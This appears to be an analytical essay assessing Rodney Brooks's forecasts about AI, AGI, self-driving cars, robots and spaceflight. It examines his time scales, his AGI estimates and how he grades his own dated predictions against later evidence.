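| Process | Time it takes | One of his examples |
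|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid lab demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model in 1943, breakthrough in image labelling in 2012 |
| Generating hype | About a year in his example | AI agents: absent from San Francisco's bus advertisements in mid-2025, on most of them a year later |
| Deploying a finished product at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, an operating system: begun in 1969; Microsoft adopted Linux, a free version, in 2012 |
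| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Home electricity, container shipping |

Brooks writes that software takes so long because some businesses wait to see how others get on and some don't want to change how they work. He gave Newsweek the example of IPv6, a new system for internet addresses. The switch was supposed to take from 2001 to 2003, but more than half of internet traffic still used the old system in 2024. Factories are slower still. In 2017, Brooks reported seeing factory computers that ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990. Most factories also relied on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one of its major manufacturers aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

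The 20-year figure is wrong for individual users. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and more than a billion people were using AI within four years. Brooks's examples spread slowly for reasons that did not apply to these users. A new internet address system is of little use until others adopt it too, and Linux had to displace software that already worked. Microsoft also had an unusually strong reason to resist Linux, because it sold a competing system. People can use a chatbot with only a phone or a browser, without replacing anything they already use.

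Companies are closer to his examples. An employee who has a chatbot polish an email is one of the billion users, but the employer has not reorganised anything. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how far AI has changed the work of firms, which would have to change before AI could reshape an economy.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products. They expect the economic effects to take decades because people, organisations and institutions adapt slowly. Their argument is stronger than Brooks's in one respect, because it does not require LLMs to be incapable of reasoning. A new mathematical proof by an LLM therefore does little to weaken it.

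### What steam suggests about neural networks

Brooks makes a different argument in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026). He reasons that even a technology that keeps succeeding eventually meets problems it cannot solve, and he uses steam power as his example.

Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. In 1769, a separate condenser made them far more efficient, and they later powered factories, riverboats and trains. By about 1838 they could carry cargo across an ocean at a profit. The steam turbine of 1884 extended the use of steam to generating electricity. But around 1900 petrol engines replaced steam in cars, and steam never suited aeroplanes or rockets. Power stations still depend on steam, but engineers stopped choosing it for new kinds of problem.

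Brooks writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, may also stop producing advances. He grants that both are having "tremendous success after success" and says that nobody knows when they will stop or how far they can go.

The comparison with steam cannot show when neural networks will be surpassed. Steam led for almost two centuries, so it could equally suggest that neural networks have a long future. Innovation also did not pause when steam fell behind, because petrol and electric motors were already available. Brooks answers that a successor takes decades to develop, so researchers should work on one now. This is sensible advice for research funders, especially if, as he told Newsweek, the rush to LLMs may draw researchers away from a hundred other promising ideas.

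If nobody knows how far neural networks can go, nobody can be sure whether they will reach AGI or stop short of it. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the dates Brooks used to give.

### The year 2200

Brooks has never held that AGI is impossible in principle. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), he considered whether people might not be clever enough to build it, just as nobody expects dolphins to build a robot dolphin. He thought it more likely that the problem was very hard. Physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein predicted in 1916, and Brooks expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years.

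The same year, the writer Martin Ford published *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI experts. Ford asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, and eighteen people answered. The earliest answer was 2029, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the latest was 2200, from Brooks, according to the book's survey chapter on the website of its publisher, Packt. In May 2019, Brooks confirmed his answer in *AGI Has Been Delayed* and wrote that he wished he had said 2300.

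The average answer was 2099, or 2093 without Brooks's. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks writes that his predictions in such surveys are usually ten or twenty times longer than those of the next most pessimistic person. That cannot be true of Ford's survey. The other 17 answers averaged 75 years from 2018, so at least one was 75 years or more, and Brooks's 182 years is less than two and a half times that.

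His 2019 post also argues that AGI will arrive late. An AGI with human abilities could drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before a car that can drive itself anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led the Google project that became Waymo, expected driverless cars to join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. On that estimate, AGI should come no earlier than about 2049. Brooks thought it would come much later, because driving uses only a small part of human intelligence.

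Brooks' reasoning holds if AGI has to include driving, but many definitions cover only intellectual work. His estimate for driverless cars, which he took from Urmson, is less secure. A reader replied with interviews in which Urmson expected small services within five years, followed by a phase-in of 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that Urmson meant full autonomy, on any road and without human help. If the reader was right, Brooks confused how long driverless cars would take to spread with when they would first work, which is the kind of confusion his four time scales are meant to prevent.

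### A mouse, a dog and a six-year-old

Three of the predictions Brooks made in January 2018, which he still listed as open in July 2026, give a better idea of what he is waiting for. NET means no earlier than the year given, and NIML means not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050.

- An AI system with an ongoing existence, in which no day repeats another, at the level of a mouse: NET 2030
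- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: NET 2048
- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence in the way a six-year-old understands people: NIML

All three tests describe a creature that lives among others and remembers what happens to it. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that LLMs would need some form of episodic memory (a record of events) and probably continuous updating to become agents that understand the flow of human life. A machine could prove great theorems and still fail all three tests, so part of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive is about what counts as AGI. Someone worried about office jobs can reasonably care more about whether a machine can prove theorems than about whether a robot resembles a dog.

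The predictions are also hard to check because each can fail only if the machine arrives early, and Brooks has not specified what a system must do to match a mouse. He wrote that explaining this would take a whole new blog post. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that he said machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029, which is slightly bolder than his own "no earlier than 2030".

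### Whether AI can speed itself up

The main objection to Brooks is that AI can help develop and install better AI, which could shorten all his time scales. In 2017, Brooks dismissed self-improving AI largely because programs understood code so badly, which is no longer true. Another of his reasons was that rapid growth can end without warning. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that pace it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Customers stopped demanding more once a device could hold a whole music collection.

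Earlier technologies also helped to produce themselves. Steam pumps made it easier to mine the coal they burned, yet steam took generations to transform transport.

The evidence from AI laboratories is mixed so far. In its October 2026 report, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

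A reader of the August 2026 essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps taking ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his examples. He attributed the mistake to a wish to live at a special time. That wish may explain why people believe change is getting faster, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

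In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. The reader was therefore right that at least one kind of delay has shrunk. The study does not show that economies now reorganise faster, because a country can adopt a technology long before most of its firms depend on it.

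Past cases give good reason to expect adoption to take decades where it depends on equipment, law and people's habits. They cannot show whether research will speed up, because no earlier technology could do so much of the research on its own successors. Brooks also chose his cases, and most of them are slow. His January 2026 scorecard includes a fast one, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. He admits he did not foresee it.

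## The dated predictions and how well they have held up

Brooks' dated predictions are a harder test than his historical examples, because he picked the examples after he knew how they had turned out. He published the predictions on 1 January 2018 and has left the original text unchanged. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. In the original post, he promised to take responsibility for whatever he got right or wrong. He reviews the predictions every January and plans to continue until 2050, when he will be 95.

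Brooks wanted to lower people's expectations. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) recalls that people in 2018 feared truck-driving jobs were about to disappear and hoped for a refuge on Mars. He has long gone against common beliefs. In a 1997 documentary quoted by Fernholz in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, he said he liked to find something that everyone was assuming and "negate that thing".

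### How Brooks scores himself

He dates his predictions in three ways:

- NET 2027 (no earlier than 2027) is wrong if the event happens before 2027.
- BY 2027 is wrong if the event has not happened by the end of 2027.
- NIML (not in my lifetime) is wrong if the event happens before 2050.

Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which set a window. Brooks colours a date green if he was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. He sometimes changes a colour later. He predicted that no US freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did, but a year later he recoloured the prediction as too optimistic. By January 2023 he had marked 14 predictions as accurate and one as too pessimistic.

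In January 2025, Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened earlier than he predicted, but where he thinks the companies have not delivered what they promised. In most of these cases, machines appear to work alone while people help them out of sight.

In July 2026 he revised the exercise again, scoring early seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 and dropping the long tables where he had collected years of comments. That left 19 predictions open, five of them NIML and none due before 2030.

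### Results so far

In January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that overall he had been a little too optimistic. These are some of the clearest and most disputed results:

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | LLMs, in 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
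| A US rocket takes people into orbit again | NET 2019, BY 2021 | SpaceX did it in 2020 |
| A second US company does the same | BY 2022 | Boeing did it in June 2024 |
| Suborbital tourist flights at least weekly | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Not achieved, in his judgement |
| Cargo lands on Mars for people to use later | NET 2026 | Nobody has sent any |
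| A driverless taxi with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Waymo, in 2024, but Brooks disputes it |

Brooks recalls that in 2018 people on social media called his electric car prediction far too pessimistic, and for a while they seemed to be right. In the third quarter of 2022, electric car sales were up 68% on a year earlier and made up 6% of the market. Brooks calculated that the same growth would take their share to 28% by 2025. But growth slowed, and the share reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers rushed to claim a tax credit that was about to end.

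The "next big thing" prediction is a weaker success. Brooks wrote in 2018 that it would be something researchers had already published papers on, and the key paper behind LLMs had appeared in June 2017. But he did not know it would be LLMs. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. He also admits he was lucky with the date, since ChatGPT came out a month before his window opened. Another problem, which he does not mention, is that he predicted something beyond deep learning, and LLMs are deep neural networks. By his own account, they are built on the same kind of network with many more layers.

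Brooks marked his prediction about the conversational agent as too optimistic because LLMs do not continuously update what they have learned. A more lenient judge might have called it a success, since ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations by 2025.

SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks doubled the wait to get 2026. He now says he fell for the hype. He also doubts that anyone will land there before 2040, though he originally predicted that people would use the cargo no earlier than 2032.

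Brooks was most surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9, a rocket he had made no specific prediction about. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by January 2026. The only faster case he mentions is the German V-2, with 3,172 fired at targets in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe. In both cases, much of the demand came from an organisation that didn't need to persuade outside customers. SpaceX itself was the customer for about half of the Falcon 9 launches, most of them for its Starlink satellites. This may explain why Falcon 9 launches grew faster than Brooks expects new technologies to spread. The Falcon 9 also shows a limit of scoring his predictions, because he loses no marks for a boom he made no prediction about.

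### The executives' forecasts

Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. By his count, none of the 18 with target years up to 2025 had come true by January 2026. Jaguar Land Rover, for instance, had promised fully autonomous cars by 2024.

Brooks chose these forecasts and judged them by his own strict definition of self-driving, so the score of zero may be a little harsh, but other evidence also suggests that the forecasts were too optimistic. Ford had aimed for 2021, but it and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. Tesla's chief executive promised a million robotaxis by 2020. At the end of 2025, Tesla's service in Austin still put an employee in the car with paying customers, and its latest target was to double a fleet of about 30. Brooks's dates would have been a much better basis for planning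 than the executives' dates.

### What the labels leave out

The way Brooks words his predictions made it easier for him to beat the executives. A NET prediction is right as long as the event hasn't happened. Of the 53 dates in his tables, 42 are NET or NIML. A few of those 42 events have happened since their dates, including the arrival of LLMs and SpaceX's first crewed flight to orbit. For most of the rest, a prediction of "never" would also have been right so far.

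The ten BY predictions are riskier, and Brooks' record on them is mixed. Several concern the mood of researchers or the press, which is hard to measure. Four are about rocket flights, which anyone can check, and he got two of those wrong.

Brooks also gives no probabilities, so his predictions can't be graded with the Brier score, which forecasters often use. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event never happens, a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance scores 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Without probabilities, Brooks' safe prediction that no Hyperloop (a proposed train in a near-vacuum tube) would run between two cities before 2050 counts as much as his risky one about electric cars.

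Brooks judges his own predictions, and his wording leaves him a lot of discretion. He predicted that "regular paying customer orbital flights" would start no earlier than 2027, and in July 2026 he scored this as correct. But Axiom had flown paying customers to the International Space Station once a year from 2022 to 2025. Brooks replies that most of the passengers were astronauts from national space agencies, so this was hardly tourism. The prediction did not mention tourism, though, and governments can be paying customers too. In the same post he said that events had proved his prediction about weekly suborbital flights correct, then conceded that he had been too optimistic.

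Brooks' willingness to mark himself down is a good sign, but admitting that he was too optimistic also strengthens his argument that technology arrives slowly. Only events that happen earlier than he predicted would count against that argument, so his treatment of those deserves the closest look.

### Did Waymo prove him wrong?

In 2018, Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still did not accept that he had been wrong, mainly because people assist the cars remotely.

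Brooks raised this objection before Waymo succeeded, writing in January 2019 that a driverless service could not have a human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But he also accepts that Waymo's remote staff advise the cars and do not drive them. By that description, nobody is operating the cars remotely, so Waymo meets his 2019 condition.

Brooks replies that in 2018 everyone understood self-driving to mean that a car needed no human input after receiving its destination. That may be so, but he has never said how rarely a car must ask for help to count as driverless. In a Hacker News discussion of Brooks' *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader complained that the standard was so broad and ambiguous that perhaps nothing Waymo did would meet it. Brooks had cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles, and the reader had heard that cars went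 more than 100 miles between interventions, but neither gave a source that others could check.

In July 2026, Brooks relaxed his definition for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote helpers, but not those with a safety driver in the front. The change worked against him because it made the prediction easier to prove wrong. He still expects to be right. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand from ten to 50 in 2027.

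But if an assisted service counts as driverless in 50 cities, it should also count in one. Brooks does not apply the relaxed rule to the 2032 prediction, and he may not regard that prediction as open. He counts six open self-driving predictions dated 2031 to 2045, but his table lists seven, and the one he left out could be the 2032 prediction.

His better objection rests on the word "arbitrary" in his original prediction. He explained in 2018 that he meant what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do, but Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from his house in the rain. Still, this is a small shortfall in a service he had not expected for another eight years. The fairest score is that he was too pessimistic, with a note about the shortfall.

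### Robots and steps

Brooks is similarly strict about home robots. He predicted that a lab demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any US home would come no earlier than 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had shown a suitable robot that could move through a cluttered home and "deal with even a single step". In July he repeated that nobody had demonstrated this, and he dismissed the homes in videos of humanoid robots as film sets.

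The part about steps was too sweeping. In September 2025, the appliance maker Eufy showed a carrier that takes a robot vacuum up and down stairs. Roborock followed in January 2026 with a vacuum that climbs on wheeled legs. Eufy's machine probably did not meet the prediction, because climbing stairs at a trade fair is much easier than getting around almost any home, with its clutter and narrow gaps. If it did, Brooks was too pessimistic by a few months. Figure's test of September 2026 took place in real homes, so Brooks' remark about film sets no longer fits the best evidence, but the three chores tested provide little evidence about stairs.

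### What others make of the scorecard

Journalists have been kinder to Brooks than some of his readers have. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented him as the person to put technology promises in perspective. It also suggested that the sceptics had been proved right when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That was premature, because Waymo kept operating and growing. Wladawsky-Berger also describes the predictions, mostly without scoring them.

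Another reader in the Hacker News discussion proposed putting the predictions on an independent forecasting platform such as Metaculus, where forecasters give probabilities and questions are settled by rules written in advance. Brooks would then have had to decide in 2018 whether remote assistance was allowed.

Brooks defends the exercise by saying that he was predicting how fast ideas, hype, products and economic change would move, not exactly what would happen. In his original post, quoted by ArcaMax, he wrote that having ideas is easy, making them real is hard and deploying them at scale is harder still. His broad predictions about speed have held up well, especially for cars and Mars. He also tries to stay within his expertise. In 2018 he almost predicted when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but he left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

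### Five predictions for 2026 to 2035

Brooks has few of the old dates left to score, but he also has five newer predictions to review each January. He published them in spring 2025 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They describe what will or will not happen before 1 January 2036, again without probabilities.

His first prediction is that successful quantum computers will directly imitate physical systems, mainly for chemistry and materials science, instead of running general programs. The clearest evidence against him would be a general-purpose quantum computer that could break the RSA encryption used online, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. By late 2024, the largest number such a machine had factored was 35 bits long, up from 4 bits in 2001. The smallest RSA numbers in use have 1,024 bits. Brooks estimates that it could take another 500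 years to factor one at this pace, but his figures imply more than 700, since (1,024 − 35) ÷ (31/23) ≈ 734. Neither number is a good forecast, because better error correction could change the pace completely. Brooks doubts that a new method will reach large-scale production within ten years.

Brooks expects the success of self-driving cars in the United States to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and those companies' profitability to depend on how often humans intervene. A large, profitable service from Tesla or any other company would disprove the first prediction. In July 2026, he still dismissed Tesla because its driverless taxis had a person in the front or in a car following behind. Zoox covered only small areas and was not really open to the public. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving in November set back the leading company but did not help a new rival catch up. Outsiders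 cannot yet test the prediction about profitability because the companies keep their intervention rates secret.

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. A robot on sale that could find and handle objects by touch as well as a person would count against the first prediction, and walking humanoids of today's design working safely within people's reach would count against the second. Agility is helping to write an international safety standard for balancing robots, but for now it plans to keep people out of reach while its humanoid, Digit, is moving. An emergency stop that cuts the power can make a balancing robot fall on someone.

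Some new evidence on dexterity comes from an October article in MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). The article found that the most advanced robots are still highly likely to fail at tasks outside their training data, but that a model from Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. This is an early sign of general skill, but it is still far from the dexterity of a human hand. Brooks' predictions may become harder to score if "humanoid" changes its meaning. He expects companies to keep using the word for robots with wheels and simple grippers, which could be safe and useful without proving him wrong.

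The fourth prediction concerns the artificial neuron, which has changed little since 1960. It multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results to an adjustable threshold *a*₀, and passes the total through a function *f* that limits the output:

*y* = *f*(*a*₀ + Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

Brooks expects that by 2036 researchers will have found several promising alternatives to today's networks but no clear winner. They have a financial reason to look, because training a large model can cost billions of dollars and its weights can fill over a terabyte of memory. He would be wrong if one alternative had replaced today's networks by then, or if no serious candidate had appeared. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't suggest that the current approach is exhausted, and Brooks acknowledges that its limits are unknown.

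Finally, he predicts that LLMs that can explain which data led to their outputs will be the key to good deployments, and that companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep LLMs under control. The first claim already looks doubtful, because programmers rely on coding agents that cannot trace their output to particular training data, and they judge the code by testing it. Brooks points to the links that Google's Gemini gives with its answers, but these only show the user pages that support an answer, not the data the model learned it from. The second claim fits coding agents well, since much of their usefulness comes from the tests and other checks around the model. It would be proved wrong if LLMs worked just as reliably without such checks.
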